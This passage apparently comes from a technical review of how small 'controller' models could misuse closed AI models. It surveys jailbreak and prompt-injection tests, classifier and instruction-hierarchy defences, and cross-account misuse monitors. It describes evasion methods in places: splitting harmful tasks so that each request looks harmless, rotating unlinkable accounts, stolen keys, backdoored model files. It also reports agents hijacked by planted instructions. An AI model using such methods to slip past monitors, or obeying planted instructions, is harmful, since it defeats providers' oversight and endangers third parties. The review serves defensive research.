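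Most of the unwanted actions were harmless, so the test measured whether a model sticks to its user's instructions, not whether the same attackers would overcome a refusal. It is still the more relevant test for an honest deployer with a corrupted controller, because a false step in a household plan, such as unlocking the front door, can do damage without looking harmful.

### Misuse without a jailbreak

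An attacker with an open-weight model and access to a closed one may not need to defeat the closed model's safeguards. Jones and colleagues divided harmful tasks so that the closed model did the difficult parts that were harmless in themselves and a weaker open-weight model did the easy parts that were harmful, which meant the closed model never produced anything malicious.

In one experiment, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together produced working code with a deliberate security flaw about 43% of the time, while neither succeeded more than about 3% of the time alone. Claude refused the task, and Llama usually wasn't capable of it. Testing each model separately would therefore have missed the risk of combining them.

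It is clearer that the effect exists than how large it is. GPT-4 judged the results, and Claude wrote the programming tasks. Two of the open-weight models already succeeded about a quarter of the time without help, so they were not very safe to begin with. One of them, Mixtral 8x7B, improved only from 25% to 31% with the best partner.

In this arrangement the closed model helps the small one, which is the reverse of guidance. But anyone who runs a controller has access to both models and can use whichever direction works. Evidence that a closed model resists hostile guidance would therefore not show that the pair is safe.

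Jones and colleagues found that attacks generally succeeded more often when either of the two models was stronger. They conclude that developers should test a model together with the other models an attacker could use, and keep testing after release, because a new open-weight model from another company can change the result. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tests defences under the same assumption, that attackers will have a weaker model that doesn't refuse harmful requests and a stronger one that does. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) gives evidence that training an open-weight model on apparently harmless answers from a safeguarded model can make it more dangerous.

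### Measured and inferred links

The route from helpful steering to a successful attack by a trained controller has several steps, and the evidence for them varies widely.

| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A small controller can change how a closed model performs on ordinary tasks | Measured | Asawa and colleagues; Li and colleagues; Lingam and colleagues |
| Its owner can remove its refusals | Measured | Panfilov and colleagues, on 22 models |
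| An open-weight model without refusals can jailbreak a current closed model | Measured, at low rates | Franco, with untrained attackers of 27 and 32 billion parameters |
| A small model can learn prompt injection from outcomes | Measured on 2025 models | Research reviewed by Kurakin and colleagues |
| Training a small controller makes jailbreaks of current closed models more likely | Inferred | Helpful steering, and trained attackers against older targets |
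| That skill transfers to other closed models | Inferred, with some contrary evidence | Helpful transfer; poor transfer according to Panfilov and colleagues |
| Guidance can extract sensitive information | Warning only | Li and colleagues |

The fifth step matters most for deciding whether controllers are a distinct risk. A fair test would compare a trained controller with the same model before training and give both the same number of attempts. Jailbreak success rates depend on how many tries the attacker has, so without that comparison, a trained controller's high score would be weak evidence that training helped.

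## Defences that judge a single exchange

Guidance reaches the provider inside an ordinary API request. The provider can check the request before passing it to the closed model, rely on the model to refuse, and check the answer before returning it.

An input classifier is a separate model that reads the prompt before the closed model answers and estimates whether it seeks something forbidden. It sees the task and the guidance but not the answer, so it must predict what the prompt will lead to. It matters little here that a machine wrote the guidance. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained theirs partly on text written by language models, including jailbreak attempts. Automation matters more because it allows many attempts. If a classifier misses one wording in a thousand, a controller can keep producing wordings until one gets through.

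The closed model receives the most information: the provider's standing instructions, the deployer's instructions, the guidance, and any documents or tool results. Its safeguard is its training to refuse harmful requests, but it doesn't always refuse them, even when they are undisguised. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports pre-release tests in which the model refused 89.00% of plainly malicious coding requests and helped with 99.82% of legitimate security work. Claude Sonnet 5 refused more of the malicious requests (92.37%) but helped with less of the legitimate work (91.55%). These tests excluded the extra safeguards that may surround the model in use.

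An output classifier checks the answer, so it can recognise working instructions for a chemical weapon without identifying who wrote the prompt or how the prompt disguised its purpose. Guidance can get past it only by making the answer itself look harmless. None of these checks helps much against the split tasks of Jones and colleagues, where every exchange with the closed model is harmless on its own.

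### Ranking instructions by source

Providers label each block of input with a role and train the closed model to favour some roles over others when instructions conflict. This ordering is the instruction hierarchy. OpenAI's version ranks the provider's system message first, then the developer's message, the user's message and the results of tools. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write it as a rule that narrows down the acceptable answers. Let $B_0$ be all possible answers and $C_i$ the answers that satisfy the role at rank $i$. Then, starting from the top,

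$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if some answer satisfies both} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the household planner example, the plan contains a hidden order to unlock the front door. If the developer's message includes an instruction to keep the door locked and the plan arrives as a tool result, the model cannot follow both, so the developer's instruction overrides the order. If the developer's message contains nothing about doors, there is no conflict, and the rule taken literally allows the order. OpenAI treats tool results as untrusted in either case, but the hierarchy gives more protection when the deployer states firm limits at a higher rank than the guidance.

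The deployer must also decide which role to give the guidance. According to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), existing methods rely on a few role labels that developers fix during training, and none of the usual labels describes a controller. Guidance in the developer's message carries the deployer's authority, so anyone who corrupted the controller would gain that authority too. Guidance in a tool result carries less authority, but the closed model might then ignore good advice as well. A deployer could measure that loss by running the same tasks with the guidance in each position. More levels of authority would allow a finer choice, although *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a trade-off between generality and specialisation when comparing five levels with three.

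This defence is much weaker against a hostile deployer, who writes both the developer's and the user's messages and can invent tool results. Only the provider's own rules outrank the deployer's instructions.

Guo and colleagues, at OpenAI, tested how far training can strengthen the hierarchy. They trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks that a program could grade, such as keeping a PIN secret when the system message says to. A second model, with its safeguards removed, wrote the conflicting lower-ranked message. It could try several versions on the current GPT-5-Mini before choosing one, so the attacks became harder as the target improved. Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. When the system message contained a safety policy, the share of unsafe answers fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. The trained model became slightly worse at ordinary conversation, where its win rate against OpenAI's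 older o1 model fell from 71% to 66%.

Robustness rose from 83% to 95% when the user contradicted the developer and from 84% to 95% when the user contradicted the system message, but it stayed at 86% when the developer contradicted the system message. The gains therefore help an honest deployer but offer no added protection against a hostile one, who holds the developer role. Anthropic reports a similar weakness in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026). The model resisted misuse better than Sonnet 4.6 overall but was slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts, which customers of Anthropic's API write themselves.

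Other work from 2026 also advises caution about the hierarchy. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites several evaluations in which closed models gave a user's request too much weight relative to higher-ranked instructions. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) points out that an established test, IHEval, gives the model ready-made tool results instead of letting it choose and run tools. A controller that reacts to feedback operates in a setting where the model does choose and run tools, so a good score on ready-made examples may not carry over.

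### Classifiers around the model

Anthropic has published the most detailed tests of input and output classifiers. Sharma and colleagues started from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. They used language models to turn the list into example prompts and answers, then varied these by translating them, rephrasing them and adding known jailbreak techniques. The output classifier scores the answer after every token (a word or part of a word), so it can stop the answer partway through.

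The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a field. The test used ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on it (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody obtained all ten answers in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One apparent success came from a software error that released up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. A provider therefore has to test the software around a classifier as well as the classifier itself.

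The prototype also refused far more harmless requests than later versions. The researchers then built a more practical version to block information about chemical weapons. It refused over 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers. It also refused an additional 0.38% of real traffic and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. The thousands of hours of human attack therefore tested the prototype, while the low rate of additional refusals was measured on the later version. The human participants could also change their approach when an attempt failed, whereas the later test replayed attacks written in advance.

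In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two weaknesses in the older design. Some attacks scattered a harmful request through innocent material, and others made the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless without the prompt. Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. This is well suited to hostile guidance, because the classifier judges the answer alongside any guidance that sets up a disguise.

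Disguises also make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on a difficult science exam, but only 32.3% and 49% under two such attacks. A controller would have to find guidance that evades the classifier without making the answer useless.

The final design adds a linear probe, a simple formula that reads the closed model's internal activations as it works. The probe costs almost nothing, because the model has already computed the activations. In a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier. The system then combines the two scores:

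$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Combining them helps because they tend to make different mistakes. Neither a deployer nor an attacker can see the activations with API access alone, so a deployer with only that access could not build this defence.

| System | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused | Added compute, relative to the older design |
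|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design: separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, but no universal jailbreak. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

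The last column compares only the added compute, so if the older design added about the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues measured, the new one adds less than 1%.

The gain in robustness is less certain, because the vulnerability counts are small. If attempts are independent, a system as vulnerable as the two-stage version would show one vulnerability or none in 198,000 attempts about 48% of the time. Even the older design would do so about 12% of the time. The groups of attackers also faced different protected models and, in some rounds, different questions and bounties.

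The fall in refusals is also smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their final design's refusal rate of 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of requests, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. Some of the refused requests were presumably harmful, so the false positive rate on this traffic is at most 0.05%, or 500 wrongly refused requests per million.

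The group adds in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and substantial effort. A trained controller would be a similar automated tool, so the bounty results alone probably understate what a skilled attacker could do. The tests also cover only weapons of mass destruction. A provider can write a constitution for fraud or malware, but it would have to measure the false positives again, since ordinary business and programming requests are much closer to those topics than to weapons.

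### Screening prompts with draft models

An input classifier has to judge a prompt without seeing the response. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (May 2026), Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues propose letting a very small model answer first. If a jailbreak written for a large model also works on the small one, the small model's answers will show that the prompt is dangerous before the large model runs.

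The small models have only 125 and 135 million parameters. One of them writes $b$ draft answers, and a separate guard model, Llama Guard 2, labels each draft as safe ($\ell_i = 0$) or unsafe ($\ell_i = 1$). The system rejects the prompt if

$$\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} \ell_i > \tau$$

In the main tests, $b$ was 20 and $\tau$ was 0.15, so four unsafe drafts were enough for a rejection. The defence can catch a jailbreak that works only some of the time on the small model, as long as it produces unsafe drafts more often than harmless prompts do.

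On average, this reduced the rate of missed attacks by 32.4% compared with running Llama Guard 2 on the prompt alone. The reduction was 57% for prompts built by a gradient-based search, but 7.74% for prompts from a method that produces more natural text. The natural-sounding prompts also transferred to small models less often. Controllers write ordinary sentences, so the lower figure probably better indicates how well screening would work on guidance.

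Another reason to expect misses is that a model with 125 million parameters may not understand a long plan well enough to act on it. It could then write harmless nonsense in response to guidance that a frontier model would follow.

Cai and colleagues report 98% accuracy on harmless prompts, or a false positive rate of about 2%. An appendix gives 95% accuracy at a threshold of 0.20, which is puzzling because a higher threshold should reject fewer harmless prompts. Even a 2% rate would mean 20,000 wrong refusals per million harmless requests, 40 times the ceiling for Anthropic's final system. That ratio is approximate because the two sets of prompts differ. Few providers could accept either error rate if they refused every flagged prompt outright. Draft screening might work better as a first stage that sends suspicious prompts to a more accurate check.

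Screening took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds per detected attack. The same guard model took far longer when it had to wait for the large model's full answer, in one case over 334 seconds. This saving applies only to attacks, because the large model still has to answer every harmless prompt after the drafts. An output classifier that scores each token would also avoid much of the wait.

All of these tests used fixed attacks on open-weight targets. Cai and colleagues did not test adaptive attacks, but argue that an attacker who optimises a prompt token by token would struggle because the draft model and the target divide text into tokens differently. That obstacle wouldn't affect a controller that writes in plain language and learns only from whether its requests get through.

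### Training against attacker models

Providers can also use their own models to search for weaknesses in the closed model, then train it on what they find. Most published work of this kind concerns prompt injection, so it applies more directly when an honest deployer's guidance has been corrupted than when the deployer is hostile.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) shows how vulnerable a model can be without its usual protections. Google DeepMind removed those protections from Gemini 2.0, planted instructions in an email or calendar entry, and checked whether the model would send a user's private details to the attacker. The researchers tried three automated attack methods in 12 settings. In every setting, at least one method found text that worked on over 70% of 500 test conversations, and finding it could cost less than $10. The method that needed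 only the model's ordinary output succeeded nearly 100% of the time in almost every setting, so an attacker gained little from also seeing the model's word probabilities.

Google DeepMind used a fourth method to produce thousands of varied attacks and added them to the training of Gemini 2.5. In a published example, Gemini 2.0 reveals a passport number, while Gemini 2.5 detects the attack and warns the user. Later experiments by Kurakin and colleagues with stronger attackers show that such training had not made Gemini models immune.

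OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a frontier model that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to attack Atlas, a browser agent that can read a user's email and act on web pages. The attacker can test each attempt in a simulator and read the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders cannot do. In one case, a planted email made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI retrained the agent on such attacks and released the new version to all Atlas users. The post gives no success rates from before or after the retraining, and it says that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

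The IH-Challenge experiments tested GPT-5-Mini against human attackers before and after training. OpenAI paid 127 remote workers to make the model break the rules in its test tasks, with a bounty for each success. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks with the original model and 11.7% with the retrained one, even though they made more attempts per task on the retrained model. Adding an output monitor, a second copy of the model that checked each answer against the instruction hierarchy, lowered the rate to 7.1%.

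The monitor's value became clear only against adaptive attackers. On fixed attacks, Guo and colleagues found that adding safeguards around the retrained model improved robustness little, sometimes worsened it, and reduced the model's capability. A provider that tested only against fixed attacks might therefore have dropped the monitor.

Guo and colleagues then trained an attacker by trial and error against the retrained GPT-5-Mini, keeping the target unchanged. The attacks rarely worked at first, but their success rate climbed throughout training, though the monitor slowed the climb considerably. The attacker began as GPT-5 with its refusals removed, a more capable model than its target, so the result may not hold for a small controller.

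### Frontier models in 2026

Anthropic's card for Opus 5 reports fixed and adaptive tests of prompt injection separately. The security company Gray Swan developed the fixed test with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several model developers. It replays 1,130 attacks from a public competition, chosen because they worked on several models. An attacker succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt against Opus 5 and 2.0% of the time with 15. The figures were 0.5% and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and 3.1% and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark. Anthropic ran this comparison itself, testing Claude without extra safeguards and the rival models through their public services, which may have included extra safeguards.

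Anthropic warns in the same card that fixed tests can give a false sense of security. Its adaptive tests of coding and computer use relied on Shade, a Gray Swan tool that improves its attacks through search, reinforcement learning and human insight. In the browser tests, professional attackers wrote the planted text. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The figures are for models that reasoned before acting.

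| Setting | Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 | 7.03%; 23 of 40 | 2.09%; 15 of 40 |
| | Opus 5 | 0.56%; 13 of 40 | 0.18%; 4 of 40 |
| Computer use, 200 attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 | 7.14%; 7 of 14 | 5.11%; 8 of 14 |
| | Opus 5 | 0.54%; 1 of 14 | 0.25%; 1 of 14 |
| Browser, 10 attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 | 31.5%; 81 of 129 | 0.08%; 1 of 129 |
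| | Opus 5 | 3.70%; 11 of 129 | 0%; 0 of 129 |

In coding, only about 45 of 8,000 attempts on the unprotected Opus 5 succeeded, but they broke a third of the scenarios. The share of scenarios broken matters more if an attacker can retry unnoticed. The coding attacker was trained on earlier models, so one trained directly on Opus 5 might do better. In the computer-use test, however, Shade optimised directly against the scenarios and broke only one of 14.

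The browser results show how much a second layer can add. The browser safeguards combine probes that inspect incoming text with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, so an attack must defeat both. Robustness in one setting is also weak evidence of robustness in another. Without safeguards, Claude Mythos 5 was slightly more robust than Opus 5 in coding, but browser attacks on it succeeded 29.7% of the time.

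Adaptive tests of jailbreaks are harder to compare, because whether an attack counts as a success depends on how much harmful detail the answer contains. VentureBeat reported in 2026 on a test of GPT-5.2 by Promptfoo, a company that tests AI security. The jailbreak success rate rose from 4.3% at baseline to 78.5% when the attack continued over several turns. A controller that revises its guidance after each refusal would have a similar advantage over one that writes a single prompt.

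None of these tests used a small open-weight controller trained to write guidance. People attacked Anthropic's classifiers, prompted models attacked Gemini, and OpenAI trained frontier models as attackers. Shade learns from outcomes, but Anthropic used it to plant instructions for agents to find, which is closer to corrupted guidance than to a deployer's jailbreak. A provider could run the missing test on its own models by repeating the IH-Challenge attacker experiment with a small model in place of GPT-5, once with the monitor and once without it.

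## Monitoring across requests and accounts

Controllers routinely divide work. The Matryoshka controller splits a maths problem into parts, and the coding controller sends new advice every five steps. The provider of the closed model sees a stream of small requests, and the deployer does not have to reveal the purpose that connects them. As with the split tasks of Jones and colleagues, that purpose can be harmful even when no single exchange contains anything a classifier would flag.

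Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a real fraud with this property. A studio ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised their members as human, but Claude played most of them. In two weeks, more than 4,700 fake personas talked with at least 25,000 real people. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and according to Anthropic the deception was not visible in any single exchange.

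Honest deployers routinely divide tasks, so division alone isn't evidence of misuse. A monitor has to identify which requests belong together, then assess what they accomplish as a group.

### The BSD benchmark

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well defences can do this. The paper was earlier titled *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*. Its benchmark is called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD), and a stateful defence is one that remembers earlier requests. The defender sees everything a user sends under one stable account, even in separate conversations, and tries to block the user before a harmful task is complete.

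The defences had to separate two sets of requests on similar subjects. One set came from questions that safety-trained models consistently refuse, and the other from questions that they almost always answer. A seven-billion-parameter model, about the size of a typical controller, wrote the requests. The table gives each detector's AUC, which is the chance that it scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

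| Detector | Without memory of the user | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, as released | 0.60 | not reported |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, retrained on such requests | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.71 | 0.86 |

Ordinary jailbreaks were easier to detect. Llama Guard scored 0.71 on them as released and 0.89 after retraining.

The design of the memory made a large difference. The simplest version kept a user's latest requests, up to about 100. It worked when half of them were harmful but failed when harmless requests displaced the earlier evidence. The version in the table kept the 30 most suspicious of up to 400 requests, and a language model read them together. This took little storage and one extra model call per new request. The larger model gained more from the memory, probably because it is better at finding a pattern across many requests.

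Even at the best AUC, 0.86, the detector ranks a harmful user below a harmless one about one time in seven. False positives also rose sharply for every classifier when only a small share of a user's requests was harmful. Single-request scores decide what enters the memory, so a request that looks entirely innocent on its own may never reach the model that could detect the pattern it belongs to.

### Monitors that read whole conversations

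*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compares 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 simulated conversations between a user, an AI agent and its tools. Some conversations contain a harmful task spread over several requests, and others contain a prompt injection in a tool result. The benchmark is therefore relevant to hostile deployers and to honest ones whose systems receive corrupted text.

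The table shows monitors built on Gemma 4, an open-weight model with 26 billion parameters. Each figure uses the best threshold that flags no more than 10% of harmless conversations. The first flag is "in time" if it falls between the agent's first harmful commitment and the step that carries out the overall goal.

| What the monitor does | Split tasks: caught | Split tasks: in time | Injections: caught | Injections: in time |
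|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the agent's latest message | 78.4% | 33.4% | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| Reads everything and judges the overall intent | 95.6% | 16.6% | no usable threshold | no usable threshold |
| Reads everything and judges the agent's current action | 94.3% | 43.3% | 99.7% | 94.9% |
| Extracts relevant quotations and scores those | 93.2% | 49.5% | 99.5% | 90.0% |

Reading the whole conversation raised the share of split tasks caught from 78% to about 95%. Even the monitor that read one message at a time had an AUC of 0.90, far above the single-request results on BSD. In many of these conversations, the agent does something openly harmful well before the final step, which gives a monitor more to detect than a series of innocent questions would.

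The monitor that judged overall intent scored close to chance on injections, with an AUC of 0.52. In the harmless conversations used for comparison, the agent received the same kind of planted instruction and ignored it. The two groups differed only in the agent's behaviour, so a monitor had to judge what the agent did.

Nearly all the mistimed flags on split tasks came too early, often on preparatory steps. An early flag can still prevent harm, so counting it as a failure is harsh. But honest work also includes preparatory steps, so a provider that acts on early flags will interrupt honest users without much evidence.

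These results probably overstate how well the monitors work. One Gemma model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated their tools, and language models decided where most of the harm began. The researchers chose thresholds on the test data, and choosing them on separate data lowered the share of split tasks caught in time by about 12 percentage points on average. Pramod and colleagues also warn that a good score is not evidence of robustness to an intentional adversary.

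### Grouping requests from different accounts

Both benchmarks assume that the provider knows which requests belong to one user or conversation. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, several of whom had worked on BSD, built a monitor that looks for related requests across accounts. It gives each request a suspicion score and converts the request and its context into a list of numbers, $e_t$, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then finds the nearest existing group by comparing $e_t$ with each group's centre, $c_j$:

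$$j^* = \arg\max_j \langle e_t, c_j \rangle$$

A request that is too different from every existing group starts a new one. If a request looks suspicious on its own, or its group has collected enough suspicious material from other sessions, a language model reads the strongest evidence together and decides whether to refuse. Comparing a request with a few group centres takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier transcript. The extra delay was negligible for about 99% of traffic.

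This benchmark's test attacks are more like those of a hostile controller than the attacks in the other two benchmarks. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b supervised GPT-5.2 on hacking exercises. With a standard set-up, gpt-oss-120b solved none of the exercises alone, but it solved 36.7% to 40.0% with GPT-5.2's help. However, it is far larger than the controllers in the steering experiments.

With 100 times as much harmless traffic as harmful, the new monitor caught 65.8% of campaigns and refused something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor with the same false positive rate caught 55%. At a more sensitive setting, the new monitor caught 85.0% of campaigns with a false positive rate of 4.30%, while the ordinary monitor had a false positive rate of 9.01% when it caught the same share. The measure of detection delay fell from 37.2 harmful steps to 25.4.

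A campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused any one of its harmful requests. This standard is generous because an attacker could continue after a single refusal. Harmful traffic is also probably much rarer in practice than in the test, and the monitor did better when there was less harmless traffic.

Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, with full knowledge of how it worked. They found that related requests could end up in neighbouring groups, which delayed review, and that ambiguous examples stayed in memory too long and caused false positives. The researchers changed the design to consult several groups at once and keep only the strongest evidence.

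In the exercise, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the attackers reused variants of the same attack under different accounts. A trained controller might be detectable in the same way, since Kurakin and colleagues found that trained attackers tend to repeat themselves. But if many firms download the same popular controller, their legitimate guidance will also look alike, and a monitor that treats similarity as evidence could group those firms together.

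### How many alerts are real

Because harmful requests are rare, most alerts from an accurate monitor can still be false. Take an illustrative example with invented numbers. Among 1,000,000 requests, 100 are harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of these with a false positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 90 harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones, so it raises about 1,090 alerts, of which about 8% are real. In general, if $p$ is the share of requests that are harmful, $r$ the share of those that the monitor catches and $f$ its false positive rate, the share of alerts that are real is

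$$\frac{pr}{pr + (1-p)f}$$

At a false positive rate of 10%, the limit in the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, the same monitor would raise about 100,000 false alerts alongside the 90 real ones.

A second check can remove many of the false alerts. If a slower model or a human reviewer keeps 90% of the real alerts and dismisses 95% of the false ones, about 81 real and 50 false alerts remain, so 62% of the remaining alerts are real. This assumes that the second check doesn't make the same errors as the first.

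Counting alerts by account can help even more. Suppose the harmless requests come evenly from 10,000 accounts. About 950 of those accounts will have at least one alert, but almost certainly none will have five. If one account sends all 100 harmful requests, its 90 alerts stand out, but if 100 different accounts send one each, each has at most one alert and looks like the 950 honest accounts.

False alerts aren't spread evenly across accounts. A company that tests its clients' security will trigger a cyber monitor repeatedly, and counting alerts by account makes the company look more suspicious each time.

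### Acting on accounts

Account-level measures depend on knowing who is behind an account. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) concludes that monitoring requests alone cannot reliably stop attackers without also blocking many honest users if the attackers can retry after a block and use accounts the provider cannot link.

Providers can sometimes link accounts through shared infrastructure. Anthropic traced one account's logins to proxies that a banned group of fake accounts had also used. The account belonged to a reseller, and more than a dozen unrelated customers used it. A monitor that stored the account's most suspicious requests would have mixed requests from several people.

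An attacker who uses a stolen API key sends requests under an honest customer's name. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a hacktivist who ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys and blended the traffic with that of the keys' owners. Banning such an account stops the attack but also cuts off the customer whose key was stolen.

Bans often stop an attacker only temporarily. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists in unsupported regions covert access to Claude. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. Bans still delay attackers and cost them money, and each investigation can improve detection.

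Identity checks make new accounts harder to obtain, but they can be defeated too. The same report describes a criminal group that used automation to pass identity verification on exchanges and marketplaces. The group also tricked victims into completing real checks on fake sites, where it captured their documents and verified sessions. Requiring identity documents adds to customers' risk of such theft and excludes people who lack suitable documents or have good reason to remain anonymous.

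A provider can limit this burden by asking for proof only when a customer wants a risky capability, such as help with dangerous pathogens. A firm that prepares tax returns would never have to explain itself. Anthropic argues for this approach in biology after investigating researchers who used Claude to redesign toxins. The work could have led to medicines or weapons, and a classifier could not determine the user's intent from the text. The burden then falls on independent researchers and small laboratories, which may do legitimate work without an institution to vouch for them.

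All of these measures work better when the provider keeps records, but keeping records reduces customers' privacy. The firm's prompts contain its clients' financial details, so it has good reason to choose a service that stores nothing. The covert virology platform used such a service to hide what its customers were asking. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor a surveillance mechanism and point out that it can send conversations to human review even when the model was about to refuse. For most of the models they tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step.

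Honest developers of controllers have particular reason to worry about false positives. Asawa and colleagues estimate that training one takes 32,000 calls, which arrive at machine speed in groups of eight on the same task. A hostile training run would produce the same pattern, but if the closed model refused 99% of its requests, the run would also leave more than 31,000 refusals on the account. A provider could probably tell the two apart better by counting refusals than by counting requests, at least when the attacker trains against the provider's own model. None of these benchmarks includes a controller's training traffic, so the idea is untested.

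### What providers have found

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) shows how detection over time worked in one serious case. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into computer systems. It named the group GTG-1002 and attributed it to the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Claude carried out an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

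The operators had told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. Over the next ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations where appropriate and worked with the authorities. It then improved its cyber classifiers and began building systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier and to investigate operations spread over many accounts.

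Anthropic detected the campaign only after some intrusions had succeeded. It doesn't say how long the campaign had been running by then, or how many legitimate customers the same signals would have flagged, so we can't judge the accuracy of its monitoring from this case. At the campaign's peak, the group sent several requests per second, so software must have been sending them, but a controller used for legitimate work could be just as fast.

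In the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude itself divided the work and passed tasks to other instances of Claude, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The campaign is therefore not a documented case of a trained small controller. Because Claude did the planning, Anthropic could observe it as well as the tasks. If a controller on the attackers' own machines had done the planning, Anthropic would have seen only the tasks and might have taken longer to notice the pattern.

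Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse, after finding them through automated safeguards and human investigations. That total doesn't measure how many accounts Anthropic missed or banned by mistake.

Some cases in the September 2026 report involve more than one model. The virology platform sent prompts that Claude would refuse to a more permissive model. On the dating apps, a small model from another company suggested replies for hired workers while Claude ran the fake personas. Neither these two cases nor the espionage and extortion campaigns described above involved a small open-weight model trained to write guidance for Claude.

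No trained controller appears in these cases, but this is only weak evidence that nobody is misusing one. Anthropic's investigators might record such an attack as ordinary scripted misuse unless the attacker also used Claude to build the controller.

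## Protecting the controller and its guidance

An attacker who corrupts an honest deployer's controller can misuse the closed model without an account of their own. The requests come from a legitimate business, so the provider is unlikely to notice, and the deployer has to do most of the useful checks.

Researchers have attacked planners, prompt optimisers and groups of cooperating models, which share some of a controller's weaknesses, but apparently not a trained controller of this kind.

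### Points of entry

A controller usually starts as a model that the deployer downloads. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) describes a publisher who hides a backdoor in such a model. A backdoor is a behaviour that stays dormant until a certain feature appears in the input. It can sit in the weights, in an add-on file of extra weights, or in a hidden instruction in the model's configuration. The attacker later sends an ordinary-looking email or support ticket, and the model inserts the attacker's text into its summary or draft reply. A controller that summarises user histories does a similar job, except that its summaries go to the closed model. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) concerns the chat template, another file that comes with the weights, which arranges messages into the form the model expects.

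The deployer trains the controller, and anyone who can alter the training examples or the scores can change what it learns. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, point out that a vendor may train on customers' requests without reading them, to protect their privacy, and look only at the overall results. Harmful examples could then go unnoticed.

In use, the controller also reads text that other people wrote, such as documents, error messages and user histories. An instruction planted in a document may affect only one task, but it can last longer if the system stores what it reads. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) describes a loop in which agents pick up malicious information from a shared knowledge base, keep it in their memories and write it back to the knowledge base, where other agents can read it. In a system that builds user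 profiles, one planted line in a customer's history could reach the closed model with every later request.

### Attacks on planners

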